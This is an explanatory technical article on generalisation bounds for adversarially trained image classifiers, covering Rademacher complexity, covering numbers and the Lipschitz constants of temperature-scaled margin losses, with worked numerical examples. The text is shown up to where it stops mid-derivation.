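# Robust generalisation bounds for adversarially trained classifiers: margin losses, temperature and covering numbers

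## What is the robust generalisation gap, and what would a bound on it tell us?

A classifier is a function that assigns one of K classes to an input, such as "cat" or "lorry" to a photograph. A neural network does this by computing K scores, called logits, and picking the class with the highest score. An attacker can make the network misclassify an image by adding an adversarial perturbation, a change too slight for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images instead of the originals. This often protects the training images far better than new ones, and the robust generalisation gap is the difference. Researchers in learning theory try to find an upper bound on this gap.

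### Robust risk on the sample and on the distribution

For an input x with true class y, the attacker may replace x with any x′ in a perturbation set B(x), usually the ball of radius ε around x in some $\ell_p$ norm. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each coordinate may change by at most ε. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained with ε = 8/255, which lets each colour value in an image change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

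A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the logits f(x) get worse for the true class y. Under attack, what counts is the largest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. Averaging this worst-case loss over the n training examples gives the robust risk on the sample, and taking its expectation over the data distribution D gives the robust risk proper:

$$\tilde R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i),\qquad \tilde R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

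The robust generalisation gap is $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$. Adversarial training searches for weights that make $\tilde R_n(f)$ small, but the network's user cares about $\tilde R(f)$. The gap can be large. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a ResNet, a deep image network, whose accuracy under attack was about 96% on its training images from the CIFAR-10 collection and 47% on the test images.

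Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so experimenters approximate it with an attack. They usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and projects the result back into the ball. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, reports the gap as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy under ten PGD steps. An attack that misses the worst point makes a network look more robust than it is. This error may differ between training and test images, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true one. The theorems below concern the exact maximum.

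### Why the bound has to hold for every network at once

Suppose we choose a network f before collecting any data, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. The network's worst-case losses on n random examples are then independent with mean $\tilde R(f)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this mean exceeds the sample average by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. The gap for adversarially trained networks is about eighty times as large.

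Hoeffding's inequality is correct, but it does not apply to a trained network, because training uses the sample to choose the network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) describes the problem in terms of bad datasets, which are samples on which a given network's training loss is misleadingly low. The inequality ensures that bad datasets are rare for each individual network, but it does not identify them. Training could therefore pick, for every sample, a network for which that sample is bad. This happens with a lookup table that stores every training image together with its perturbation set and guesses everywhere else. If the perturbation sets of different classes do not overlap, the table's robust training error is zero whatever the sample, so it cannot be used to predict the table's robust error on new images.

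Uniform convergence solves this problem. The proof shows that, with high probability, the gap is small for all networks in a class F simultaneously, rather than for each network separately. The class might contain every network of a given depth and width whose weight matrices have norms below stated limits. The guarantee then covers whichever member training selects, even though the selection depends on the sample. However, the bound must be large enough to cover the worst network in F, even if training would never find it. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls this a very strong requirement, and it causes much of the looseness of the bounds for deep networks.

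### Rademacher complexity

How bad the worst member can be depends on how flexible the class is, and Rademacher complexity is a way to measure flexibility on the sample at hand. Flip a fair coin for each training example, writing $\sigma_i=+1$ for heads and $\sigma_i=-1$ for tails. Then search F for the network whose losses are high on the heads and low on the tails, and average its score over all coin flips. With worst-case losses in place of ordinary ones, this is the adversarial Rademacher complexity:

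$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max_{x'\in B(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ stands for the set of worst-case loss functions that the networks in F produce. If the class can match coin flips, then a good match to the training data is weak evidence of anything.

An example with two training images shows how this works, using a loss of 1 when the attacker succeeds and 0 otherwise. A class with a single network has complexity 0, since its losses agree with the coins as often as they disagree. A class of two networks, one failing only on the first image and the other only on the second, has complexity 1/4. A class that can produce all four patterns of failure has complexity 1/2, the maximum for losses between 0 and 1. At that value the theorem below becomes vacuous, because its bound includes twice the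 complexity.

**Theorem.** Let the loss take values between 0 and C. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)\;\le\;\tilde R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Yin and colleagues derived the robust form from the ordinary one, with an extra factor of C on the complexity term. Xiao and colleagues correctly dropped that factor, because multiplying a loss by C already multiplies its complexity by C.

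The proof for ordinary losses is short, and *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of the textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, and Sutherland's *Rademacher Complexity* (2024) both give it line by line. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap in the class by at most C/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent data, therefore keeps that gap close to its expected value with high probability. This step adds one copy of $C\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the bound. The next step bounds the expected value by introducing a second "ghost" sample of n examples, whose average loss replaces the expected loss. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping their i-th examples changes nothing on average, and each difference can be given a random sign. Bounding the two samples' terms separately then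 gives twice the expected Rademacher complexity. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the expected complexity with the complexity on the actual sample. Because the complexity is multiplied by 2, this adds two more copies of the term, making three in all.

The same argument applies when there is an attacker, because a worst-case loss is still a function of (x, y) with values between 0 and C, and the examples are still independent. The attacker makes only the middle term harder to bound. With C = 1, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so whether the theorem is informative depends on how well one can bound $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})$.

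The bound also gives a lower limit on complexity. If F contains a network with a robust gap of 0.49, then, barring an unlucky sample, the complexity of the class is at least (0.49 − 0.018)/2, or about 0.24, and no proof can reduce it below that. *Does Order Matter* (2026) applies this reasoning to regression with squared loss, where fitting the training data too closely forces a robust gap, and the gap forces a minimum complexity on the class of robust losses. Yin and colleagues point out that Rademacher complexity closely tracks the largest gap in a class, from above and from below. It is therefore an accurate measure of the gap for the worst network in the class, but it may be a poor measure of the gap for the network that training returns.

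### From nearby weights to a small gap

Computing the complexity directly would mean solving a hard optimisation problem over all networks for every pattern of coin flips. Proofs instead bound the number of different networks the class contains at a given precision. This counting uses four notions.

The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the largest score among the others. If the logits are (2.0, 1.5, −0.3) and the first class is correct, the margin is 0.5. If the attacker can push the logits to (1.4, 1.6, −0.2), the margin falls to −0.2 and the network misclassifies the input.

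The error count jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero, so two almost identical networks can have entirely different losses. A *surrogate loss* is a continuous replacement that is never smaller than the error count, after rescaling if necessary. The usual textbook example is the ramp loss, which equals 1 for margins of 0 or below, equals 0 for margins of γ or above, and falls linearly in between. For γ = 1, the two margins just given have ramp losses of 0.5 and 1, compared with error counts of 0 and 1.

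A *Lipschitz constant* is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. The ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ in the margin. If every logit moves by at most 0.05, the margin moves by at most 0.1. For γ = 0.5, the loss then moves by at most 0.2, so its Lipschitz constant is 4 when the change in input is measured by the largest change in any logit.

A *covering number* is the smallest number of elements needed so that every member of a class lies within ζ of one of them. Xiao and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that outputs wx, where the weight w is between −M and M and the input x is no larger than B in size. Two weights that differ by at most ζ/B give outputs that differ by at most ζ, so a grid of MB/ζ weights is enough. For M = 2, B = 3 and ζ = 0.5, 12 weights cover the infinitely many classifiers in the class.

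The proofs link these in steps. Nearby weights give nearby logits, and because the loss is Lipschitz, nearby logits give nearby losses. A finite grid of weights therefore yields a finite list of loss patterns, and every network in the class has a loss pattern near one on the list. The shorter the list, the less well it can match random coin flips: by Massart's lemma, N patterns with entries between 0 and 1 have Rademacher complexity at most $\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. By the theorem, low complexity means a small gap.

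The single-weight classifier, for now without an attacker, shows how large the terms in the bound are. It has two classes and one score, so its margin is wx or −wx, depending on the label. With M = 2 and B = 3 as before, and γ = 0.5, the scores must be accurate to 0.0005 for the losses to be accurate to 0.001. This requires 6/0.0005 = 12,000 grid points. On 50,000 examples, Massart's lemma gives 0.0194, and the rounding error adds 0.001. Doubling the sum and adding the confidence term of 0.018 gives a bound of about 0.06 on the gap.

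A guarantee of six percentage points is useful. But a grid with k points for each of p weights has k^p points in total, so log N grows in proportion to p. If each of a million weights needed the same 12,000 points, the complexity bound would be about 19, when even 1/2 is too large. Methods such as Dudley's integral, which combines covers at many precisions, give tighter bounds, but the growth of log N with p is the basic reason why counting arguments work poorly for deep networks.

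One step of the proof fails in its simple form when an attacker can perturb the inputs. The worst perturbation of an image generally differs between two networks, so the proof can no longer compare their logits at a common input.

### A bound on the gap, a bound on the error, and a certificate

People often run together three kinds of guarantee that answer different questions.

A bound on the robust generalisation gap limits how much worse a network does on new attacked inputs than on the attacked training set, but the network may do badly on both. For example, a classifier that always predicts "cat" has almost no gap. Xiao and colleagues measured a robust gap of zero for a conventionally trained VGG-19, because the attack succeeded on every training and test image.

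Adding the training loss to the bound on the gap gives a bound on the *robust error*, the probability that an attacker can make the network misclassify a new input. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) gives the general form for ordinary losses: the expected loss is at most the sample average of a surrogate that dominates the loss, plus a complexity term. (The paper defines complexity with an absolute value and an extra factor of 2, so its constants look different.) The robust version for K classes has the same form. For a γ fixed in advance, the robust error is at most the fraction of training examples whose margin the attacker can push down to γ or below, plus the complexity and confidence terms of the theorem with C = 1. That fraction again refers to the exact worst case. Estimating it with PGD tends to give too small a number, and the sum is then only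 an estimate, not a guaranteed bound.

In a different approach, *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) bounds the worst-case expected loss itself by a quantity that is efficient to compute from the data. Its attacker shifts the whole data distribution within a fixed budget instead of moving each input within its own ball.

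A *certificate* concerns a single input and guarantees nothing about any other. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes certified robustness as a mathematical proof that a model gives reliable outputs under a stated model of the attack. For example, if the network's top score leads the runner-up by 0.5, and this lead provably changes by at most 4 per unit of distance the input moves, then no perturbation smaller than 0.125 can change the prediction. (The 4 is a Lipschitz constant of the network with respect to its input, whereas the chain above needed the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the logits.) The proof does not involve a random sample or a class of networks. It also does not use the true label, so it can certify that a wrong prediction is stable.

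Certificates can still give an error bound. We can run a finished network on 10,000 fresh labelled images and count those that it misclassifies or fails to certify. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the network's robust error is at most the fraction of such images plus 0.014. No complexity bound for a deep network is nearly that precise, which raises the question of why one would be useful.

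Nagarajan lists three possible uses for a generalisation bound: explaining why a network generalises, predicting how well it will do, and improving how it is trained. Testing on fresh data serves prediction very well but explains nothing, since good results on one set of new data don't show why the network does well on another. Nagarajan argues that a bound meant to explain generalisation should use only information that the learner had. Nagarajan also suggests judging such bounds less by their numerical value than by whether they rise and fall with the real gap, for example as the training set grows or the labels get noisier. A bound that is far too large may or may not track the gap in this way.

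## Why is a temperature-scaled margin loss Lipschitz in the network's output?

The counting argument works only if nearby logits give nearby losses. The loss function alone determines how much the loss can change for a given change in the logits, so we can calculate this exactly.

Let z = f(x) be the vector of K logits. A loss is L-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant in z is at most L. This constant depends on the norm used to measure the distance between two logit vectors. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest absolute change in any single logit, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

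### The margin and the ramp loss

The margin is $M(z,y)=z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j$. Take two logit vectors a and b, and let k be the highest-scoring rival class in b. The largest rival score in a is at least $a_k$, so

$$M(a,y)-M(b,y)=(a_y-b_y)+\big(b_k-\max_{j\ne y}a_j\big)\le (a_y-b_y)-(a_k-b_k).$$

Swapping $a$ and $b$ bounds the opposite difference in the same way, though possibly with a different rival class. So the margin changes by at most the difference between the changes in two logits. In $\ell_\infty$, each of these changes is at most $\|a-b\|_\infty$, so the constant is 2. In $\ell_2$, the inequality $|u-v|\le\sqrt2\,\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$, with $u$ and $v$ as the two changes, gives a constant of $\sqrt2$.

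Neither constant can be improved. If the correct logit falls by 1 and the largest incorrect logit rises by 1, the margin falls by 2, while the logits move a distance of 1 in $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt2$ in $\ell_2$. The ratios of margin change to distance are therefore 2 and $\sqrt2$.

Published proofs often use the constant 2 in both norms. Xiao and colleagues, for example, bound the change in the correct logit and the change in the largest rival logit separately, each by the full Euclidean distance. This is valid but loose, because two different logits cannot both change by the full distance. Their complexity bound for K classes is proportional to the constant, so replacing 2 with $\sqrt2$ would make it about 29% smaller.

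The sharper value also appears in work on certificates. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives the factor for any $\ell_p$ norm as $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This is 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt2$ for $\ell_2$. If a network's logits move no further than its input does, both measured in $\ell_2$, a margin of 0.5 certifies a radius of $0.5/\sqrt2$, or about 0.35. The looser constant of 2 would certify only 0.25.

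When one function feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply. The ramp loss has slope at most 1/γ in the margin, and the margin has Lipschitz constant 2 in $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt2$ in $\ell_2$ with respect to the network's output, so the loss has constants 2/γ and $\sqrt2/\gamma$ respectively. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) uses the $\ell_\infty$ version to derive robust generalisation bounds.

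### The soft margin loss and its gradient

The ramp loss is convenient in proofs but awkward in training. It equals 1 at every negative margin, so its gradient is zero on misclassified examples and gradient descent cannot correct them. The soft margin loss keeps rising as the margin falls:

$$S_{m,T}(z,y)=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y}\exp\Big(\frac{z_j-z_y+m}{T}\Big)\Big).$$

Each rival class adds a term to the loss that grows quickly once its score comes within the offset m ≥ 0 of the correct class's score. The temperature T > 0 determines how abruptly this growth begins.

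With m = 0 this is the usual cross-entropy loss with temperature. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class, and

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{(z_j-z_y)/T}\Big).$$

For the gradient, define for each rival j

$$p_j=\frac{\exp((z_j-z_y+m)/T)}{1+\sum_{k\ne y}\exp((z_k-z_y+m)/T)},\qquad q=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j .$$

These are the softmax probabilities of the rivals after we add m to each rival's score and divide all scores by T. Their sum q is less than 1, because the correct class always keeps some probability. Differentiating the loss gives

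$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j}=\frac{p_j}{T}\ \ (j\ne y),\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_y}=-\frac{q}{T}.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of these derivatives. The rivals contribute q/T in total and the correct class contributes another q/T, so

$$\|\nabla S\|_1=\frac{2q}{T}<\frac2T.$$

For the $\ell_2$ norm, the squares of the $p_j$ add up to at most the square of their sum, so

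$$\|\nabla S\|_2=\frac1T\sqrt{q^2+\sum_{j\ne y}p_j^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,q}{T}<\frac{\sqrt2}{T}.$$

K does not appear in either bound, because the rivals share a total probability below 1 however many there are. By contrast, the loss in Weston and Watkins's support vector machine, a classifier trained to achieve large margins, adds a separate penalty for every rival whose logit comes too close to the correct one. When all K − 1 penalties are active, the derivative is −(K − 1) for the correct logit and 1 for each rival, so the $\ell_1$ norm is 2(K − 1). *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) gives a generalisation bound for this machine that grows linearly with K.

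### Why the dual norm gives the constant

It may seem odd that the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient should give the Lipschitz constant in $\ell_\infty$. By the mean value theorem, the difference in loss between a and b equals $\nabla S(c)\cdot(a-b)$ for some point c on the line between them. Hölder's inequality bounds this product in two ways:

$$|\nabla S\cdot(a-b)|\le\|\nabla S\|_1\,\|a-b\|_\infty,\qquad |\nabla S\cdot(a-b)|\le\|\nabla S\|_2\,\|a-b\|_2 .$$

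A norm paired with another in this way is called its dual. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual, so the soft margin loss is $2/T$-Lipschitz in $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt2/T$-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$.

Suppose each logit can change by up to 0.01. The loss rises most if the correct logit falls by 0.01 and every other logit rises by 0.01. To first order, each change then adds 0.01 times the absolute value of the loss's derivative with respect to that logit, so the total increase is 0.01 times the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient.

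With ten equal logits, m = 0 and T = 1, each rival has probability 0.1, so q = 0.9 and the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is 1.8. Lowering the true class's logit by 0.01 and raising each rival's by 0.01 increases the loss by 0.018, from 2.303 to 2.321. The gradient's Euclidean norm is only 0.95, so multiplying it by 0.01 would predict about half the actual rise.

The constants 2/T and $\sqrt2/T$ are the smallest that work for all logits. As one rival's score rises far above all other scores, q approaches 1 and nearly all of it comes from that rival, so both gradient norms approach these constants.

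### Multiplying the loss by T

Multiplying a loss by T multiplies its gradient by T, so the loss $T\,S_{m,T}$ is 2-Lipschitz in $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt2$-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$ at every temperature. Prach and Lampert (2022) trained image classifiers with this loss in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. They subtracted the offset from the correct logit, which has the same effect as adding it to every other logit.

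As T becomes small, this loss approaches the hinge loss max(0, m − M), which is zero once the margin reaches m and rises with slope 1 below that. To see how close the two are, write $h_j=z_j-z_y+m$. Then

$$T\,S_{m,T}=T\log\Big(e^{0}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{h_j/T}\Big).$$

The sum inside the logarithm has K positive terms, so it is at least its largest term and at most K times that term. The largest of the numbers 0 and $h_j$ is max(0, m − M). Taking logarithms and multiplying by T gives

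$$\max(0,\,m-M)\;\le\;T\,S_{m,T}\;\le\;\max(0,\,m-M)+T\log K .$$

The loss exceeds the hinge loss by at most T log K, which for K = 10 is 2.30 at T = 1 and 0.23 at T = 0.1. The difference reaches this maximum when every rival trails the correct class by exactly m.

Prach and Lampert chose m = √2 and T = 1/4. Their networks are 1-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$, so a margin of √2 certifies a radius of 1. They report that with this temperature the gradient magnitude stays close to 1 for examples with a margin below 1/2. This is consistent with the formula for q, which gives at least $1/(1+e^{(0.5-\sqrt2)/0.25})$, or 0.975, at a margin of 1/2. Since q is the size of the derivative of $T\,S_{m,T}$ with respect to the correct logit, such examples still contribute a nearly maximal gradient through that logit during training.

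Multiplying the loss by T removes T from the Lipschitz constant, but it also shrinks the loss of a misclassified example by the same factor, so the guarantee on the error rate does not improve.

Temperature is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the logits. If we multiply the logits, m and T by the same positive number, $S_{m,T}$ does not change. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) make the same point for two classes in *Pay attention to your loss*, where the temperature multiplies the logits and so corresponds to 1/T here. Halving T has the same effect on cross-entropy as doubling the network's output, which also doubles the network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input. If the weights are unbounded, rescaling the last layer can cancel any choice of T, so the constant 2/T is informative only together with a bound on the weights or the logits.

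Once the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed, the choice of temperature matters a great deal. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default temperature of 1 for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy. After adjusting the loss parameters, they reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small 1-Lipschitz network.

Prach and Lampert raised the temperature T from 1/64 to 1 and the offset m from √2/16 to 4√2. Accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images fell from 79.8% to 59.8%, while the share of images that the network classified correctly with a certified radius of 1 rose from zero to 30.8%. Because m/T was the same in every run, the experiment measures the effect of the loss's scale relative to the logits and cannot separate the effect of T from that of m.

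### A bounded alternative

The sigmoid loss at margin $M$ and temperature $T$ is $1/(1+e^{M/T})$. It is close to 1 for badly misclassified examples, equals 1/2 at margin 0 and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. When the loss has value $s$, its slope with respect to the margin has size $s(1-s)/T$, which reaches its maximum of $1/(4T)$ at $s = 1/2$. The margin is Lipschitz in the network's output with constant 2 in $\ell_\infty$ and $\sqrt2$ in $\ell_2$, so the loss is Lipschitz with constants $1/(2T)$ and $\sqrt2/(4T)$ respectively.

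This is a quarter of the constant for the soft margin loss at the same temperature, but part of that advantage is lost when bounding the error. The sigmoid loss is only 1/2 at margin 0, where the error counts as 1, so the bound has to use twice the sigmoid loss, which has an $\ell_\infty$ constant of 1/T. At T = γ/2 this equals the ramp loss's constant of 2/γ. The doubled sigmoid then resembles a smoothed ramp, with a tail in place of the sharp corner at γ. It also has the ramp's weakness in training, since it is nearly flat where the network is badly wrong.

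### Why the choice of norm matters when there are many classes

With many classes, the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant can give a much worse bound than the $\ell_\infty$ constant, even though $\sqrt2/T$ is smaller than $2/T$. Suppose a cover approximates each of the $K$ logits to within $\zeta$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is then at most $\zeta$, so the error in the soft margin loss is at most $2\zeta/T$. The $\ell_2$ distance can be as large as $\sqrt K\,\zeta$, so the $\ell_2$ constant only guarantees an error of at most $\sqrt{2K}\,\zeta/T$. This bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is about 2.2 for ten classes and 22 for a thousand.

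The same difference appears in contraction inequalities, which bound the Rademacher complexity of the losses by that of the network's outputs. For a network with a single output, the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the outputs. Maurer (2016), in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities*, extended this to K outputs for losses that are L-Lipschitz in $\ell_2$:

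$$\mathbb E\sup_{f}\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,L\;\mathbb E\sup_{f}\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_{ik}\,f_k(x_i).$$

The right-hand side has a separate coin flip for every example and every output. If the outputs can vary independently, this side is the sum of K separate complexities and grows in proportion to K. Limiting the outputs jointly reduces this growth. Maurer shows that for linear classifiers whose whole weight matrix has Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) at most B, the double sum is at most $B\sqrt{K\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$, which grows only as $\sqrt K$.

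Foster and Rakhlin (2019), in *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, use the $\ell_\infty$ constant instead. For any class of networks with bounded outputs, they bound the complexity of the losses by $L\sqrt K$ times the largest complexity of any single output, up to logarithmic factors. The complexity of each output must be its worst-case value over all samples of n inputs, not its value on the actual sample.

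They show with an example that this condition is necessary. The sample contains K kinds of input, with n/K copies of each. Output k is +1 or −1 on inputs of kind k and 0 on all others, and the loss is the largest output. Each output can correlate with random signs on only n/K of the examples, so its complexity on this sample is small. The loss can correlate with them on all n examples, and its complexity is at least $K/\sqrt8$ times that of a single output. In the worst-case sample for output k, all n inputs are of kind k, which increases that output's complexity by a factor of $\sqrt K$ and makes up the difference.

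Lei and colleagues reduce the dependence on the number of classes K to a logarithm for multinomial logistic regression (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) and for Crammer and Singer's support vector machine. They replace the K-output classifier with a single linear function evaluated at nK points, one for each pair of an example and a class. Accuracy in $\ell_\infty$ means accuracy at each of these points. Their bound multiplies the complexity of the single function by $\sqrt K$. If one norm limit covers the weights of all classes together, that complexity falls as $1/\sqrt{nK}$, so the factors of $\sqrt K$ cancel and the bound depends on K only logarithmically. With a separate limit for each class, the joint norm could be $\sqrt K$ times as large, and the bound would regain a factor of $\sqrt K$.

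Mustafa and colleagues prove that the bound can still grow only logarithmically in $K$ under adversarial attack, and they note that all earlier robust bounds grew at least as fast as $\sqrt K$.

The $\ell_2$ constant is still the right choice when a proof controls the Euclidean distance directly. Xiao and colleagues limit the Frobenius norm of the last weight matrix. This limits the Euclidean change in all K logits at once, so they need no separate factor for the number of classes. They note that their bound can still depend on K, because the last layer has K rows and its norm may grow with them.

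### Where the constant is pessimistic

The constant 2/T describes the steepest part of the loss, and a well-trained network has few examples there. The probability of the correct class in the gradient formula is 1 − q, and it equals $e^{-S}$. Hence

$$\|\nabla S\|_1=\frac{2}{T}\big(1-e^{-S}\big)\le\frac{2S}{T}.$$

The gradient is small where the loss is small. An example with a loss of 0.05 has a local Lipschitz constant below 5% of the global one. Since q is at most $(K-1)e^{-(M-m)/T}$, the gradient shrinks exponentially once the margin M exceeds m, and it shrinks faster at low temperatures.

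At high temperatures, using a local Lipschitz constant instead of the global one improves the bound less. Béthune and colleagues show that for two classes, when T is large compared with the margin M, the loss is approximately log 2 − M/(2T). This is a straight line with half the greatest possible slope, so the global constant is only about twice the local one, whether the answer is right or wrong.

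A uniform convergence proof cannot simply use the smaller local constant, because the class also contains networks with large losses on the sample. An attacker makes this worse by moving each input to where the loss is highest, and for most networks the loss is also steeper there. Some proofs use the link between small losses and small gradients to get bounds that shrink faster with n.

### The range of the loss

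The confidence term in the generalisation theorem is proportional to the largest value the loss can take. The ramp and sigmoid losses never exceed 1, but the soft margin loss has no upper limit. If every logit lies between −R and R, then $z_j-z_y\le 2R$, and

$$S_{m,T}\le\log\big(1+(K-1)e^{(2R+m)/T}\big)\le\log K+\frac{2R+m}{T}.$$

Lowering T therefore increases the confidence term as well as the Lipschitz constant.

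| Function of the logits | Constant in $\ell_\infty$ | Constant in $\ell_2$ | Range for logits in [−R, R] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | √2 | −2R to 2R |
| Ramp loss | 2/γ | √2/γ | 0 to 1 |
| Soft margin loss (cross-entropy if m = 0) | 2/T | √2/T | 0 to log K + (2R + m)/T |
| Soft margin loss times T | 2 | √2 | 0 to T log K + 2R + m |
| Sigmoid loss | 1/(2T) | √2/(4T) | 0 to 1 |

Capping the loss removes the dependence on R. On any misclassified example, at least one rival class scores at least as high as the correct class, so the soft margin loss is at least $c=\log(1+e^{m/T})$. If we replace the loss by c wherever it exceeds c and divide by c, the result lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 on every misclassified example, so it is a valid surrogate for the error count. Capping cannot increase a Lipschitz constant, so the $\ell_\infty$ constant is at most 2/(Tc).

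### An example with ten classes

Suppose K = 10 and m = 1. The correct class scores 2.0, one rival scores 1.5 and the other eight score −0.3, so the margin and the hinge loss are both 0.5.

At T = 1, the close rival contributes $e^{0.5}=1.65$ to the sum inside the logarithm, and the eight distant rivals contribute $e^{-1.3}=0.27$ each, or 2.18 in total. The loss is log(1 + 3.83) = 1.57. Together, the distant rivals contribute more than the close one, although none of them is a likely wrong answer.

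At T = 0.1, the close rival contributes $e^{5}\approx 148$ and the other eight together contribute about 0.00002. The loss is 5.01, and multiplying it by T gives 0.501, almost exactly the hinge loss.

The table also includes a confident example, where the correct score rises to 5.0 and the other scores stay the same, giving a margin of 3.5.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft margin loss at margin 0.5 | 1.57 | 5.01 |
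| The same loss times T | 1.57 | 0.501 |
| Local $\ell_\infty$ constant at margin 0.5 | 1.59 | 19.9 |
| Local $\ell_\infty$ constant at margin 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.0000000003 |
| Global $\ell_\infty$ constant, 2/T | 2 | 20 |
| Sigmoid loss at margin 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.007 |
| Global $\ell_\infty$ constant of the sigmoid loss | 0.5 | 5 |

At T = 0.1, the global Lipschitz constant is nearly exact for the example with margin 0.5 but far too large for the confident one. If a cover determines each logit to within 0.01, the proof has to allow for an error of 0.2 in the loss, even on confident examples where the true error is negligible. At T = 1, it has to allow for an error of only 0.02.

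Suppose all logits lie between −5 and 5. The soft margin loss is then at most 2.3 + 11 = 13.3 at T = 1 and 2.3 + 110 = 112.3 at T = 0.1. With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the confidence term is 0.018 times this upper limit, or 0.24 at T = 1 and 2.05 at T = 0.1. Multiplying the loss by T leaves the term unchanged at T = 1 and reduces it to 0.20 at T = 0.1. For the capped loss, c is 1.31 at T = 1 and 10.0 at T = 0.1, and dividing the loss by c makes the confidence term 0.018 at both temperatures.

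## What does changing the temperature do to the guarantee?

Raising the temperature T lowers the soft margin loss's Lipschitz constant, 2/T, and so tightens the bound on the generalisation gap for that loss. But it also lowers the loss assigned to each error. We have to divide by this smaller value to turn a bound on the loss into a bound on the robust error, which cancels some or all of the gain.

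### The cost of an error

As noted for the capped loss, every misclassified example costs at least $c=\log(1+e^{m/T})$. The worst-case loss divided by c is therefore at least 1 on every input that the attacker can break. With both risks computed from the soft margin loss,

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac{\tilde R(f)}{c}\;\le\;\frac{\tilde R_n(f)}{c}+\frac{\text{bound on the gap}}{c}.$$

The complexity part of the gap bound is proportional to 2/T. After the division, the effective Lipschitz constant is

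$$\frac{2}{T\log(1+e^{m/T})},\qquad\text{where}\quad T\log(1+e^{m/T})=m+T\log(1+e^{-m/T}).$$

The last term is positive, grows with T and tends to 0 as T does. If m is positive, the effective constant is therefore below 2/m at every temperature and tends to 2/m as T falls to 0. The raw constant 2/T goes to infinity in that limit, but the loss on an error grows at the same rate. In the same limit, the loss divided by c and capped at 1 becomes the ramp loss with γ = m.

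Ordinary cross-entropy has m = 0, and the loss on a misclassified example is at least log 2 at any temperature. The effective constant is therefore 2/(T log 2), or about 2.9/T, which grows without bound as T approaches 0.

In both cases the effective constant keeps falling as T rises. The problem at high temperatures comes from the other term, the training loss divided by c.

### When the temperature is too high

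Dividing the score differences by a very large T makes them all nearly zero. The loss then tends to log K on every input, however confident the network is, while c tends to log 2. For ten classes their ratio tends to log 10/log 2 ≈ 3.3, so the bound on the error rate tends to 330%. Capping the loss at c reduces this to 100%, which is still vacuous.

We can work out where this begins. An example costs less than one full error only if its loss is below c, which simplifies to

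$$\sum_{j\ne y}e^{(z_j-z_y)/T}<1.$$

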